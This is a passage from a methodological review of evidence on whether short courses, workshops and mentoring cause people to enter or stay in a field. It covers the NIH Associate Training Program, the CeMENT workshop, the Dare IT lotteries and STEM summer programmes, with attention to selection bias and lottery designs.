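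In a later study, *A cross-institutional analysis of the effects of broadening trainee professional development*, Brandt, Sturzenegger Varvayanis and colleagues (2021) examined career workshops, site visits and internships for about 1,700 PhD students at ten US universities. They wanted to know whether these activities distracted students from research, so finding no difference was reassuring. Participants published 0.09 fewer papers on average, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 fewer to 0.48 more. Because students chose whether to take part, this estimate combines the effects of training and selection. The interval still makes the null result easier to interpret, since it shows that a gap of one whole paper in either direction is unlikely.

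### Who goes to a boot camp

Selection could have hidden a benefit from boot camps. If the students who attended would otherwise have finished their first year 0.3 standard deviations behind their classmates, and the boot camps raised their performance by the same amount, the measured difference between the two groups would be zero.

Feldon and colleagues partly guarded against this for the writing scores by also comparing them after adjusting for what each student had written before the PhD. But a single piece of writing is a noisy measure of ability. If the adjustment removed half of the initial gap, a true benefit of 0.3 would show up as 0.15, which would usually be too small for a study of this size to detect. Martin also doubted that applicants write their research proposals without help from supervisors, and such help would make the starting scores noisier still. The publication counts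 and the questionnaires about belonging had no measurement from before the PhD.

Boot camps may instead have attracted mostly keen, well-prepared students, in which case the comparison would overstate the camps' benefit and the true effect would be below zero. Three background covariates are not enough to determine which kind of student was more common among the 48.

All 294 students had already chosen the field by enrolling in life-science PhDs, so the study provides no direct evidence about field switches. It compares students' skill, productivity and belonging. The most relevant evidence it could have provided is whether boot camps kept students from leaving, but the comparisons would not show such an effect because the analysis excluded 23 students who withdrew from their PhDs.

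Training can also affect skill and career choice differently. In *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program* (2026), students on a two-year programme had higher ratings of research skills and more publications than those on a compressed one-year version, but were not significantly more likely to enter graduate school. The two-year students may have published more only because they had another year to do so.

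### Short courses for researchers new to a field

More direct evidence on switching comes from implementation science, the study of how to get proven health practices into use. From 2011 to 2015 the NIH ran a week-long course for researchers new to the subject, and accepted 199 of 1,100 applications. *Building capacity* (Vinson, Clyne and colleagues, 2019) compared the 197 who attended with 125 rejected applicants whose scores were within one standard deviation of the trainees' average. By 2018, 30% of the trainees and 18% of the rejected applicants had presented at the field's main annual conference, where reviewers chose the presentations blind. Trainees also won funding for 25% of their NIH grant applications in the field, compared with 19% for the rejected applicants.

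The 12-point gap in conference presenters is worth taking seriously because everyone in both groups had wanted to enter the field. But the selectors had preferred the trainees. Nine people were rejected at first, then reapplied and got in. Vinson and colleagues counted them only as trainees, which removed some of the most persistent applicants from the comparison group.

Much of the difference in publishing between trainees and rejected applicants can exist before the training. *Mentored training and its association with dissemination and implementation research output* (Jacob, Gacad and colleagues, 2020) evaluated a longer programme for cancer researchers, with two five-day summer institutes and two years of mentoring. After the year in which they applied, 65.5% of the 55 fellows published in implementation science, compared with 31.9% of the 47 rejected applicants, a gap of 34 percentage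 points. But 36.4% of the fellows and 14.9% of the rejected applicants had already published in the field by the end of the year they applied, a gap of 21 points before the programme could have had much effect.

The rejected applicants also had less time to publish, because more than half applied in the final year, compared with a quarter of the fellows. After adjusting for time, earlier publications in the field and career stage, Jacob and colleagues estimate that the fellows' odds of publishing in the field were 2.9 times those of the rejected applicants (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 7.5). Some of the fellows' publications may have come from the programme itself, since fellows planned joint papers at the summer institutes. The selectors also rated applicants on their commitment to implementation science, which earlier papers only partly measure.

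## Research training for physicians at the National Institutes of Health, 1965 to 1975

A much larger study compared participants in the NIH's Associate Training Program with rejected applicants over their whole careers. From 1953 the programme brought newly qualified doctors to the NIH campus in Bethesda, Maryland, for two or three years of research under established scientists. The training lasted far longer than an intensive course, so it is a poor guide to the effects of a few weeks' training, but the same selection problem arises.

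Azoulay, Greenblatt and Heggeness followed 3,075 men who applied to the training programme between 1965 and 1975, tracing their careers to 2017, when the youngest was 65 (*Long-term Effects from Early Exposure to Research*, 2019; final version in *Research Policy*, 2021). Of the men who attended, 69% took a first job focused on research, compared with 46% of those who did not attend. Azoulay and colleagues attribute about 17 points of that gap to the programme.

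### How the draft changed the applicants

In the late 1960s the US military drafted about 6,000 of the 9,000 doctors who graduated each year. Associates at the NIH served as officers of the US Public Health Service, which counted as military service, so the programme appealed to many young doctors who had little interest in research.

In 1963, before the war escalated, about 21% of eligible male graduates applied. By 1971 the share may have reached 80%, though that figure is anecdotal. After the 1973 peace agreement effectively ended the draft, the NIH could not fill its places for the following year. Donald Fredrickson, who helped choose the associates and later directed the NIH, said the programme would never have been as popular or competitive without the draft.

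In 1970 a man might have applied only to stay out of the army, so the applicants probably included a smaller share of men already committed to research than a voluntary course would attract. Some doctors had wanted a place regardless of the war. *Drafting Doctors*, a history from the American Association of Immunologists, describes John Fahey, who heard about the programme at Harvard in 1950, three years before it opened, and saw it as an excellent career opportunity.

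The NIH screened the written applications and invited a small number of applicants to Bethesda, where laboratory heads interviewed them and chose whom to admit. The official criteria were intellectual attainment and demonstrated interest and ability in research. So although the draft weakened the link between wanting to do research and applying, the selectors could still favour applicants likely to become researchers.

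### The cards found in 2015

Most of the application files no longer exist. Index cards for the successful applicants survived, and researchers had already digitised them, but everyone assumed that the cards for the other applicants were gone. In 2015 the NIH archivist, Barbara Harkins, found boxes of these cards by chance at the National Archives, covering men who had come for an interview but had not joined the programme. AI alignment programmes that keep the forms of people they reject already have this kind of record.

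Azoulay and colleagues used the cards to assemble a comparison group of 1,146 men for the 1,929 attendees. Everyone in both groups had applied and passed the first screen. They left out 33 women and 22 graduates of foreign medical schools, whose reasons for applying may have had little to do with the draft. They traced careers through licensing records, CVs, obituaries and similar sources, and lost track of only 13 applicants.

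The comparison group has two weaknesses. First, it includes only 78 men who applied between 1965 and 1969, compared with 959 attendees, so the results depend mostly on later applicants. The estimated effect on research-focused first jobs is about 17 points for both 1965–69 and 1970–72, but the 95% confidence interval for the earlier period runs from about 4 to 31 points. Second, there is no record of who received an offer. Some of the 1,146 may have declined a place, and those men may have cared less about research than those who accepted.

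Before the cards were found, researchers had to use other comparison groups. *The Vietnam War and Medical Research* (Khot, Park and Longstreth, 2011) compared associates with a random sample of medical school faculty who had graduated in the same years. The associates were 1.5 times as likely to become full professors, twice as likely to chair a department and three times as likely to become deans.

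Those ratios cannot show whether the programme turned doctors into researchers, because everyone in the comparison group already had an academic job. The group therefore includes no match for a trainee who would have gone into private practice without the NIH. Most of the comparison faculty had also never passed the NIH's selection process, so the ratios reflect selection as well as training.

Prizes are even harder to interpret. HistoryNet, a popular history site, reports that four of the roughly 200 doctors who entered in 1968 later won Nobel Prizes, although they had arrived with little or no research experience. Azoulay and colleagues count seven laureates among all the attendees in their study and none among the other applicants. If attendees and non-attendees had been equally likely to win, the chance that all seven winners would be attendees was about 4%. The difference is therefore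 probably not due to luck, but good selection could explain it as well as good training could.

### Weighting by the chance of selection

The men who attended had stronger records when they applied than those who did not attend. About 45% had published, compared with 33% of the others, and 38% belonged to the medical honour society Alpha Omega Alpha, compared with 26%. They had also applied to more NIH institutes (3.9 on average, against 2.9), which may mean they were keener.

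Azoulay and colleagues adjusted for such differences with a method called inverse probability weighting, which has three steps:

1. Use the recorded traits to estimate each man's probability of attending, p.
2. Give each attendee a weight of 1/p and each non-attendee a weight of 1/(1 − p).
3. Compare the outcomes of the two weighted groups.

To see why this works, suppose the only recorded trait is whether an applicant had published, and that 100 applicants had and 100 had not.

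| Applicants | Attended | Attendees who took research jobs | Did not attend | Non-attendees who took research jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with a publication | 80 | 64 (80%) | 20 | 12 (60%) |
| 100 without one | 40 | 20 (50%) | 60 | 18 (30%) |

Overall, 70% of attendees and 37.5% of non-attendees took research jobs, a gap of 32.5 points, but the gap within each row is only 20 points. The overall gap is wider because two thirds of attendees had published, compared with a quarter of non-attendees.

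Published applicants had a 20% chance of not attending, so each of the 20 non-attendees gets a weight of 1/0.2, or 5, and together they represent all 100 published applicants. Each of the 60 unpublished non-attendees gets a weight of 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and together they represent all 100 unpublished applicants. The weighted rate is 45% for non-attendees and, by the same method, 65% for attendees. The gap is 20 points, the same as within each row.

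These weights estimate the average effect on all applicants. To estimate the effect on attendees alone, which is the course effect defined earlier, we weight attendees by 1 and non-attendees by p/(1 − p). In this example, this effect is also 20 points, because the programme helps both kinds of applicant equally.

The real model had 372 possible predictors, including publications, doctorates, medical schools and the hospitals where applicants planned to train, and a procedure that drops weak predictors kept 151. Before weighting, attendees averaged 1.0 publications and non-attendees 0.6. After weighting, both averaged about 0.84, and no other difference the researchers checked was statistically significant.

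Weighting can balance only recorded traits. The table above would look the same if the programme had no effect and the interviewers had picked, from men with equal records, those who were more likely to become researchers anyway. The method assumes that this did not happen, an assumption called "unconfoundedness" that cannot be tested with the data.

### Raw and adjusted gaps

The table shows career results in percentages and percentage points. The "research elite" are Nobel laureates, members of the US national academies of sciences or medicine, and holders of two prestigious research awards.

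| Outcome | Attendees | Non-attendees | Raw gap | Adjusted effect, all applicants | Adjusted effect, attendees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First job focused on research | 69.4 | 46.0 | 23.4 | 17.0 | 15.3 |
| First job in academia | 75.7 | 57.2 | 18.5 | 11.3 | 8.5 |
| Last job focused on research | 51.9 | 30.0 | 21.9 | 19.2 | 17.5 |
| Joined the research elite | 7.7 | 2.2 | 5.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |

Recorded selection explains about a quarter of the raw gap in research-focused first jobs, roughly 40% of the gap in academic first jobs, and more than half of the gap in elite honours.

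The third row helps to rule out acceleration. Many attendees and non-attendees later left research, but the adjusted gap between the two groups remained at the end of their careers.

The abstract describes participants as "twice as likely" to choose a research-focused position, but this is a ratio of odds, and the ratio of probabilities is much smaller. If the effect on attendees was 15 points, about 54% of them would have gone into research without the NIH, so the programme made them about 1.3 times as likely to do so. Tian and Pearl's bounds then imply that between 22% and 66% of the attendees who took research jobs would not have done so without the programme. If the programme deterred nobody from research, the figure is 22%.

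Attendees also published more, averaging 78 articles after their training compared with 37 for non-attendees. Adjusting only for graduation year and for having a PhD, Azoulay and colleagues estimate that attendees published 92% more articles and received 132% more citations. Weighting reduces these estimates to 64% and 78%. The researchers say weighting reduces their estimates by 25 to 50%, depending on the outcome, but their figures for patents imply a reduction of nearly 60%.

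To estimate research output, Azoulay and colleagues also weighted the men by their estimated chance of leaving research, because doctors in purely clinical jobs have little reason to publish. The weighting is meant to show how much each group would have produced if everyone had stayed, and it works only if the records capture why some men left.

### How much hidden selection it would take

Azoulay and colleagues tested the publication result in several ways. The few non-attendees whose records made attendance almost certain received very large weights. Leaving out the men with the most extreme weights reduces the estimated effect from 64% to 52%, and a stricter cut-off reduces it to 46%. Azoulay and colleagues describe this as a slight increase, but the estimates fall. Matching men by medical school, graduation year and publication record leaves only 1,036 men and gives an estimate of 92%.

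The effect is also large among the 1,837 applicants who had published nothing, at 170% for graduates of the top ten medical schools and 68% for the rest. But hidden selection could be more of a problem in this group, because interviewers had little evidence of these men's research ability and would have had to rely more on impressions that nobody recorded.

The economist Emily Oster's method tests how sensitive an estimate is to hidden selection. It measures how much adding recorded traits to the analysis changes the estimate and improves prediction of the outcome. From these two changes, it calculates how strongly unrecorded traits would have to be related to attendance, relative to the recorded ones, to reduce the effect to zero. Oster suggests treating a ratio above 1 as a sign of a robust result. The ratio is 1.7 for publications, and across six measures of research output it ranges from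 1.5 for NIH grants to 2.3 for patents.

These ratios depend on how much the unrecorded traits could add to the share of variation explained. Azoulay and colleagues followed Oster's advice and assumed an increase of at most 30%. That limit may be too low for careers of nearly forty years, since a medical student's record probably predicts such long careers poorly. Raising it to 60% would roughly halve the ratios, bringing the one for publications down to about 0.9.

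The researchers did not calculate such a ratio for career choice, but a rough estimate is possible. Recorded traits account for 8 of the 23 points in the raw gap for research-focused first jobs, leaving a 15-point effect on attendees. Unrecorded traits would have to matter about twice as much as all the recorded ones together to account for that effect. If the missing trait were enthusiasm for research, and enthusiasts were 40 points more likely to take a research job, enthusiasm would have to be 38 points more common among attendees than among non-attendees with similar records (0.38 × 40 ≈ 15). Having published was only 13 points more common among attendees. Hidden selection that strong seems unlikely, but weaker selection could easily have produced several of the 15 points.

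The selectors had information that the researchers lack. Applications included transcripts and references, which no longer exist, and the laboratory heads met every man in the sample. In *Fauci, Anthony S. (2001)*, an interview by the NIH's history office, the immunologist Anthony Fauci said his mentor Sheldon Wolff would tell young doctors that he could see they were going to be good. Fauci thought Wolff had a spectacular ability to pick people. But Fauci was one of the people Wolff picked, and his account mentions no picks that went wrong.

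Others involved in the selection were less confident. Fredrickson called choosing applicants extremely difficult because very few had done any research. Harold Varmus, who later won a Nobel Prize for work on cancer genes, believed his literary education helped him get selected more than his interest in hormones did. His interviewer, Ira Pastan, was married to a poet who complained that Pastan's colleagues seldom talked about books.

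Azoulay and colleagues also cite research suggesting that unstructured interviews add little to a CV. In 1979, state lawmakers forced the University of Texas medical school in Houston to admit 50 applicants it had rejected after interviews. They did about as well as their classmates. This is good evidence that interviews poorly predict who will do well in medical school, but weaker evidence about the NIH, where an interviewer could learn a lot about whether a doctor wanted a research career just by asking. If the NIH had kept interview scores, researchers could have compared men just above the cut-off with those just below it.

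The kind of research attendees did is a better argument for a training effect. Among men who published at all, attendees produced an estimated 120% more basic science articles but only 12% more ordinary clinical articles, and the second estimate is indistinguishable from zero. Selecting for general talent should have increased both. Azoulay and colleagues doubt that interviewers could have spotted an aptitude for one style of research. Laboratory heads may still have preferred men who liked laboratory work, which would produce some of the same pattern. But we would also expect this pattern if the men learned laboratory methods at the NIH, much as Stent and Benzer did on the phage course.

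Length of stay is less informative. Men who stayed at least three years published an estimated 106% more than non-attendees, compared with 49% more for those who left after two. But by the end of the second year, the laboratory heads knew much better who was good at research and could encourage those men to stay.

### Why the draft lottery was no help

Economists often deal with hidden selection by finding an instrument, which is something that randomly changes people's chance of attending and affects their careers in no other way. The military draft seems to offer one, because from 1969 the US government used a lottery based on birth dates to choose which young men to draft. Angrist used this lottery in 1990 to study the effects of military service. If unlucky numbers had pushed some doctors to the NIH, researchers could have compared them with doctors who had lucky numbers.

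The draft lottery did not apply to these doctors in practice. They had already deferred their service to finish their education, and the military could call them up regardless of their birth dates. Azoulay and colleagues checked this by assigning 1,898 applicants the numbers their birth dates would have drawn in the lotteries of 1969 to 1971. The 978 whose numbers would have been called were not significantly more likely to attend the NIH training than the rest. The lottery therefore cannot be used to estimate the effect of attending.

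Assigning the training places by lottery would have separated the effect of training from that of selection. Azoulay and colleagues find it paradoxical that medical research depends on randomised trials while its funders seem to consider them inappropriate for training. They suggest that programmes with more applicants than places should plan their evaluation from the start.

### What the other applicants did instead

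Many of the 1,146 non-attendees also learned to do research, usually at university hospitals. Only one appears to have served in the Vietnam theatre. Attendees spent six or seven months longer in training overall, although the NIH programme took at least two years. The study therefore compares NIH training with other training, much of which included research. The effect of NIH training could be larger when compared with no research training.

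To test whether research training anywhere would have had the same effect, Azoulay and colleagues left out 218 non-attendees who had started their careers straight after residency and were the least likely to have had such training. If it would have, the gap between attendees and the remaining non-attendees should have shrunk. The estimated effect on careers rose slightly, while the effect on publications fell from 64% to 48%. The career results suggest that the NIH offered something other hospitals did not, but leaving men out because of what they did after applying can introduce a new selection effect.

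For men who applied between 1973 and 1975, the estimated effect on publications was only 15% and was not statistically significant. Azoulay and colleagues think the most likely reason is that good research training had become easier to find elsewhere. When rejected applicants have better options, the same programme can have a smaller effect.

### Fauci's account of his own career

Azoulay and colleagues open their paper with an answer Anthony Fauci gave the NIH's history office, which had asked how the programme had helped his career. He had by then directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases for more than a decade. "It did not help it, it made it," he said in *Fauci, Anthony S. (1998)*. He said that without the programme he would probably have served in the Navy, returned to New York Hospital and been "practicing medicine right now on 69th Street and First Avenue".

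This is a self-reported counterfactual, and his other statements complicate it. In the 1998 interview he said that the NIH had been his first choice, that he wanted laboratory experience, and that he had planned to work at Cornell's medical centre in New York as an academic physician, dividing his time between patients and research. In an earlier interview, *Fauci, Anthony S. (1989)*, he said he came to the NIH because "I didn't have any choice", but also that a successful research project in medical school had led him to apply to the institute he later ran. In The Science Survey's *America’s Epidemic Point Person* (2023), a student newspaper interview, he described his plan simply as practising medicine at the New York hospital.

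These versions could all be partly true, but they lead to different answers, because an academic physician doing part-time research might well count as a researcher in the study by Azoulay and colleagues, while a doctor in private practice would not. If their estimate is right, slightly more than half of the attendees would have gone into research even without the NIH. Fauci's student project and his plans suggest his chances were, if anything, better than that.

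He has stronger evidence that he needed the programme for the career he actually had. In the 2001 interview he called his decision to return to the NIH a close call. His research had started to go well, and Wolff offered him a permanent post and a laboratory. Both happened because he was already there, and without them he would probably never have become the institute's director. But he might still have become a researcher without the programme.

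The NIH's history office collected many such accounts from former associates. There is no matching set of interviews with the 1,146 men who went elsewhere, though about 46% of them also started out in research. Some of them might have credited a different hospital with making their careers.

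## Workshops and courses that admitted by lottery

Azoulay and colleagues had to allow for anything the NIH's interviewers noticed about applicants but didn't write down. When organisers draw names at random, their impressions of applicants can't affect who gets a place. Winners and losers of the draw then differ only by chance, both in what the application form records and in things it doesn't, such as motivation and savings. Their average Y₀, the rate at which they would switch fields without the course, is therefore the same apart from chance. This removes the selection effect, so the gap between their switching rates estimates the course effect.

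Organisers who admit by lottery usually reject unsuitable applications first and draw lots among the rest. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a course, and the organisers judge 200 suitable and admit 100 of those by lot. Comparing winners with losers measures the course's effect on people like the 200, but not the effect it would have on the other 800. If the screening favours people who would switch fields anyway, winners and losers will both switch at a high rate, and the measured effect will be small. The small effect would be a correct finding, and it would give the organisers a reason to screen differently.

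### Two days for women economists

In 2004 a committee of the American Economic Association began running CeMENT, a two-day mentoring workshop for women in junior posts at research universities. Each participant circulates a paper beforehand, and a small group of peers and senior women in her field discusses it for about an hour. The senior women also hold panels on publishing, grants and the tenure process, in which a university decides whether to make someone's post permanent.

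The workshop had more applicants than places. For its first six cohorts, from 2004 to 2014, the organisers chose participants by lottery within each research field, where they might take five of eight applicants. They told all applicants that the choice was random, so the women who missed out had no reason to see it as a judgement of their work.

Ginther, Currie and colleagues (2020), in *Can Mentoring Help Female Assistant Professors in Economics?*, looked up where these women were working in autumn 2018. They left out recent graduates who could not yet expect tenure and compared 202 women who had won the lottery with 163 who had lost. They could not trace seven women and assumed those seven had left the tenure track. The table gives the estimated effects of attending, in percentage points.

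| Outcome in 2018 | Effect | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Tenured or tenure-track job | +11.0 | 5.6 |
| Tenured or tenure-track job at a top-100 institution | +15.9 | 5.7 |
| Tenure anywhere | −5.3 | 5.9 |
| Tenure at a top-50 institution | +9.3 | 4.1 |
| Tenure at an unranked institution | −12.0 | 4.9 |
| Last job outside academia | −9.5 | 5.3 |

The 95% confidence interval for the first row runs from about 0 to 22 points, so the result is barely significant at the 5% level. The fall in non-academic jobs is not significant at that level. Without the final cohort, about half of whom had not had time to get tenure, the two estimates shrink slightly to 10.5 and −8.2 points, and neither is significant at 5%. The workshop probably kept some women in academic research, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

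Attending had no significant effect on tenure overall. Attendees more often had tenure at highly ranked institutions and less often at unranked ones, and these differences roughly cancel out. Attendees were also 16 percentage points more likely to be on the tenure track but not yet tenured (the first row of the table minus the third). Some of them may have moved to departments that take longer to decide on tenure, so a later survey could find an effect in either direction.

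All of this evidence concerns staying in a field. The applicants were already economists in research jobs. By a rough calculation from the published averages, about 67% would have held a tenured or tenure-track job in 2018 without the workshop.

### Losers who got in later

Of the 163 women who lost the draw, 42 applied again and 28 eventually attended. Counting those 28 as attendees, or dropping them, would bring back the selection effect, because women who apply twice probably want the career more than women who give up. Vinson and colleagues had the same problem with their nine repeat applicants.

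The standard remedy is to compare people by the group the draw put them in, whatever they did afterwards. This intention-to-treat comparison measures the effect of winning the draw, which is smaller than the effect of attending if some losers attend too.

To recover the effect of attending, Ginther and colleagues used the original draw as an instrument. The arithmetic, leaving aside their adjustments for cohort and for years since the doctorate, is simple:

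1. All the winners attended, and so did 28 of the 163 losers (17%). Winning therefore raised attendance by 83 percentage points.
2. Suppose that winners were 9 points more likely than losers to have a tenured or tenure-track job.
3. If winning affected careers only through attendance, the effect of attending is 9 / 0.83, or about 11 points.

The result applies to women whose attendance depended on the draw. It leaves out women who would have kept applying until they got in, and the workshop might have helped them more or less than the others. The assumption in the third step would fail if losing the draw discouraged people, but that is less likely because the organisers were open about the lottery.

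Ginther and colleagues found no significant differences in background between participants and non-participants. But their percentages fit only groups of 230 and 135, the numbers of women who ever attended and who never did. The comparison is reassuring, but it doesn't directly test whether the lottery produced similar groups.

Repeat applicants also caused an error in the first version of the paper, from March 2020, in which three women who had applied twice appeared in both groups. Separately, the researchers had matched an outdated attendance record to the data on publications and grants. They corrected both mistakes later that year, which changed the estimates but not the conclusions.

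Attendees published about 1.6 more papers before tenure than they otherwise would have, according to the corrected figures. Ginther and Na (2021), in *Does Mentoring Increase the Collaboration Networks of Female Economists?*, asked whether attendees wrote these extra papers with people they had met at the workshop. Using data on 512 women in eight cohorts, they estimate that attending added three co-authors before tenure. But only 20 of the 3,161 papers these women published before tenure were written with a mentor or another participant. Ginther and Na conclude that the workshop's advice helped women find collaborators elsewhere, though they had expected the new co-authors to come from the workshop itself.

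Comparisons between lottery winners and losers are less reliable in the later cohorts than in the first six, because a policy change after 2014 gave earlier applicants an opportunity to attend. Winners in the larger sample had also received their doctorates about a year earlier than losers, on average. But the results are similar for the women in the original study, with an estimated 3.5 extra co-authors.

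### Polish women looking for technology jobs

*Effective and Scalable Programs to Facilitate Labor Market Transitions for Women* (Athey and Palikot, 2022) comes closer to measuring a field switch, because nobody in the study worked in technology when she applied. It evaluates two programmes run by Dare IT, a Polish organisation that helps women into the industry. Both programmes are for women who already have some technical skills, and both are part-time, so neither is an intensive course in the sense used here.

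The first, Mentoring, pairs each participant with a woman who works in technology for weekly sessions over four months. Mentors normally choose whom they want from the applications, which include short videos. Athey and Palikot asked 160 mentors to name two favourites instead of one, so that they could draw lots between the two. Nine mentors refused because they did not want to put effort into choosing someone they might not get, and the other 151 took part.

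The second programme, Challenges, is a 16-week online course that costs about $15 per person. Participants complete six assignments written by people in the industry and finish with a project, such as a design for a mobile app, that they can show to employers. Applicants only had to declare that they met the requirements. Athey and Palikot selected 200 of the 425 applicants by lottery.

A year later, research assistants looked up the women's jobs on LinkedIn without knowing who had won the lottery. The last column of the table gives Tian and Pearl's bounds on the share of switchers who would not have switched without the programme.

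| Programme | Winners with a technology job | Losers with a technology job | Effect in points (standard error) | Share of switchers who needed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentoring | 92 of 151 (60.9%) | 67 of 147 (45.6%) | 15.3 (5.7) | 25% to 89% |
| Challenges | 63 of 166 (38.0%) | 58 of 218 (26.6%) | 11.3 (4.8) | 30% to 100% |

The results for Mentoring are almost the same as for the first invented course. If neither programme put anyone off a technology career, the lower figures of 25% and 30% are the right ones, and 70 to 75% of the women who switched would have done so anyway. Sampling error also makes these figures uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 7% to 40% for the 25% figure and roughly 6% to 48% for the 30% figure.

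About half of Mentoring's effect came from women taking technology jobs instead of other new jobs. Mentoring raised the chance of having any new job by only 7.8 points, which is not significant, but it lowered the share with a new job outside technology from 12% to 4%. Some mentored women seem to have held out for a technology job when they would otherwise have taken something else. The drop in jobs outside technology also makes it less likely that mentored women only appeared to do better because they kept their LinkedIn profiles more up to date, since that should have raised both kinds of recorded jobs.

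The definition of a technology job covers almost any position at a technology company except in finance, law, accounting and personnel, so a woman who moved into marketing at a software firm would count as having switched.

### How much the estimates depend on whom one counts

Even with a lottery, evaluators have to decide how to count people who drop out. Four of the women who won a mentor found technology jobs before the programme began and withdrew, and the losers from the same pairs took their places. Athey and Palikot excluded the four winners and counted their replacements as mentored. If everyone were counted in her original group, the effect of winning would be between about 14 and 19 points, depending on how many of the replacements found technology jobs.

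Other analysis choices lower the estimate. Using only the 126 pairs with data on both women gives 11.9 points with a standard error of 6.3, which is not statistically significant at the 5% level. Leaving out women whose profiles gave only the year they started a job reduces the gap to about 9 points.

Challenges had a larger version of the same problem, since 17 winners found technology jobs before it started. Athey and Palikot exclude these winners from the main estimate. An intention-to-treat comparison would include them, and counting them as switchers raises the effect from 11.3 to 17.1 points. But the study only counts a job as new if it began in February 2022 or later, so it may have missed losers who found jobs in those same weeks. If it did, 17.1 is too high. If losers found early jobs as often as winners did, and the study missed all of those jobs, excluding those losers too would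 reduce the main estimate to about 9 points.

Among the other 183 winners, 41 never submitted an assignment. They still count as winners, because dropping them would mean comparing a more diligent group with all the losers. If access to the programme did nothing for those 41, the effect on women who did the work was nearer 15 points than 11. But the 41 could use the programme's webinars and discussion forum, so they may have gained something.

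### What the mentors' choices reveal about selection

The design of the Mentoring study also allows a direct measurement of the selection effect, which is rarely possible. Athey and Palikot tracked 468 eligible applicants whom no mentor chose, and about 28.6% of them found technology jobs. Without the lottery, an evaluator would probably have compared mentored women with these rejected applicants. The identity from the start of this reference then gives:

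60.9 − 28.6 = 15.3 (course effect) + 17.0 (selection effect)

Selection would have accounted for more than half of the 32-point gap. The comparison already looks better than most, because all these applicants wanted a technology job and had the basic skills for it. Matching on age and education might have removed part of the selection effect, since the women mentors chose were far more likely to be over 30 and to have a science or engineering degree. But mentors had also watched the videos, and no set of recorded traits would fully capture what they saw.

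Mentors with management experience picked women with weaker prospects. Of their candidates who lost the draw, 38% found technology jobs anyway, compared with 55% of the other mentors' candidates. Mentoring by managers raised the rate by 26 percentage points, while mentoring by the others had an estimated effect of 0.2 points. Managers may also have had better contacts, so selection may not explain the whole difference. Still, the other mentors seem to have mostly chosen women who did not need their help.

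The contrast between mothers and other women is even larger. Among women who lost the draw, 24% of mothers and 53% of the others found technology jobs. Mentoring raised these shares by 35 and 7 percentage points, respectively. Therefore, among mentored women who switched, at least about 60% of mothers and 12% of the others needed the mentoring to do so. These figures are imprecise because only about 40 mothers had a mentor, but an average of 25% could easily hide differences of this kind.

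### Summer programmes for high-school students

Cohodes, Ho and Robles (2022), in *STEM Summer Programs for Underrepresented Youth Increase STEM Degrees*, followed 2,084 American students who had applied to summer programmes in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) at an elite technical university. The programmes mainly serve groups underrepresented in these fields. One lasts six weeks and another lasted one week, both full-time and on campus. A third runs online for six months, with a five-day visit.

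All three programmes seem to have kept students on a path they had already chosen. At the end of the summer, 93% of both lottery winners and losers planned to study a STEM subject. Within six years of leaving high school, 52% of students who got no place had earned a STEM degree. Cohodes and colleagues estimate that the offer of a place raised this share by 11.5 percentage points for each of the two residential programmes (standard errors 6.3 for the six-week programme and 5.5 for the one-week programme) and by 2.8 points for the online one (standard error 2.2). These are intention-to-treat estimates, so they include students who declined their places; between 77% and 87% accepted.

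The residential estimates depend on more than the draw. Staff worried that a full lottery might leave the best applicants with nothing, so in the 2015 and 2016 cohorts the highest-ranked students drew among the three programmes, and the rest drew between the online programme and no programme. The 2014 cohort had three tiers instead of two, with the same result that nobody drew between a residential programme and nothing. Cohodes and colleagues had to link the two groups through the online programme, in effect adding two differences:

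- residential compared with online, among the highest-ranked students: about 9 points
- online compared with no programme, among the others: 3 points

This gives about 12 points, assuming the online programme would have helped both groups equally. Neither 9-point difference is significant at the 5% level on its own. A shorter paper by the same team, *Residential versus Online?* (Cohodes, Ho and colleagues, 2024), concludes that only the in-person programmes increased STEM degrees. The results favour that conclusion but don't rule out that the online programme did nearly as well.

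The programmes probably led to these degrees by changing where students applied to college. Students who lost the lottery applied to the host university about a third of the time, and being offered a place in any of the programmes more than doubled that rate. Winners also attended other elite colleges more often, where graduation rates are higher. A week on campus could plausibly change where a 17-year-old applies, even if she learns little science there.

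### Length, outcome and follow-up

The table compares the lotteries. Rates are in percentages and effects are in percentage points. The CeMENT rate is the rough calculation given above.

| Programme | Length | Outcome | Follow-up | Rate without it | Effect (standard error) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CeMENT | 2 days | Tenured or tenure-track job | 4 to 14 years | 67 | 11.0 (5.6) |
| Summer, one-week | 1 week | STEM degree | 7 years | 52 | 11.5 (5.5) |
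| Summer, six-week | 6 weeks | STEM degree | 7 years | 52 | 11.5 (6.3) |
| Summer, online | 6 months, part-time | STEM degree | 7 years | 52 | 2.8 (2.2) |
| Challenges | 16 weeks, part-time | Technology job | 1 year | 27 | 11.3 (4.8) |
| Mentoring | 4 months, part-time | Technology job | 1 year | 46 | 15.3 (5.7) |

Longer programmes did not have clearly larger effects. The six-week summer programme cost about $15,000 per student and the one-week version $2,000, yet their estimated effects on STEM degrees were the same. But the standard errors are so large that one could easily be twice as effective as the other. The outcomes of a workshop for professors and a programme for teenagers are also too different to compare fairly.

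The estimates may cluster around 11 points partly because the studies are small, not because they agree on the size of the effect. With a standard error of 5.6 points, an estimate has to reach about 11 to be significant. If the true effect were 6 points, a study like CeMENT's would usually find no significant effect, and any significant estimate would be at least 11. The true effects are therefore more likely to be smaller than these estimates than larger.

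Only the Polish study measures people entering a field they did not work in, and it stops after a year. The gap for Mentoring was as large at twelve months as at four, and the gap for Challenges grew from 8.9 to 11.3 points, so applicants who lost the lottery were not catching up in that period. They could still catch up later, as in the second invented course. The two studies with long follow-up concern people who were already economists or already planned to study STEM. So none of these lotteries shows that a short course caused lasting field switches, although together they make it hard to argue that a few days or weeks can't change a career.

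A lottery also cannot show whether the people a workshop helped took jobs that others would have got. Top economics departments have few permanent posts, so a woman who got one because of CeMENT may have displaced an equally good economist, perhaps a woman who lost the same lottery.

### Is it fair to draw lots?

People who run selective programmes often dislike lotteries because they feel that the strongest applicants deserve the places and that chance should not decide something so important to a career. For a similar reason, the staff of the summer programmes kept 19 places in the six-week programme out of the 2014 draw, to make sure that certain urban areas had students. People raise the same objection to proposals to randomise places on alignment fellowships.

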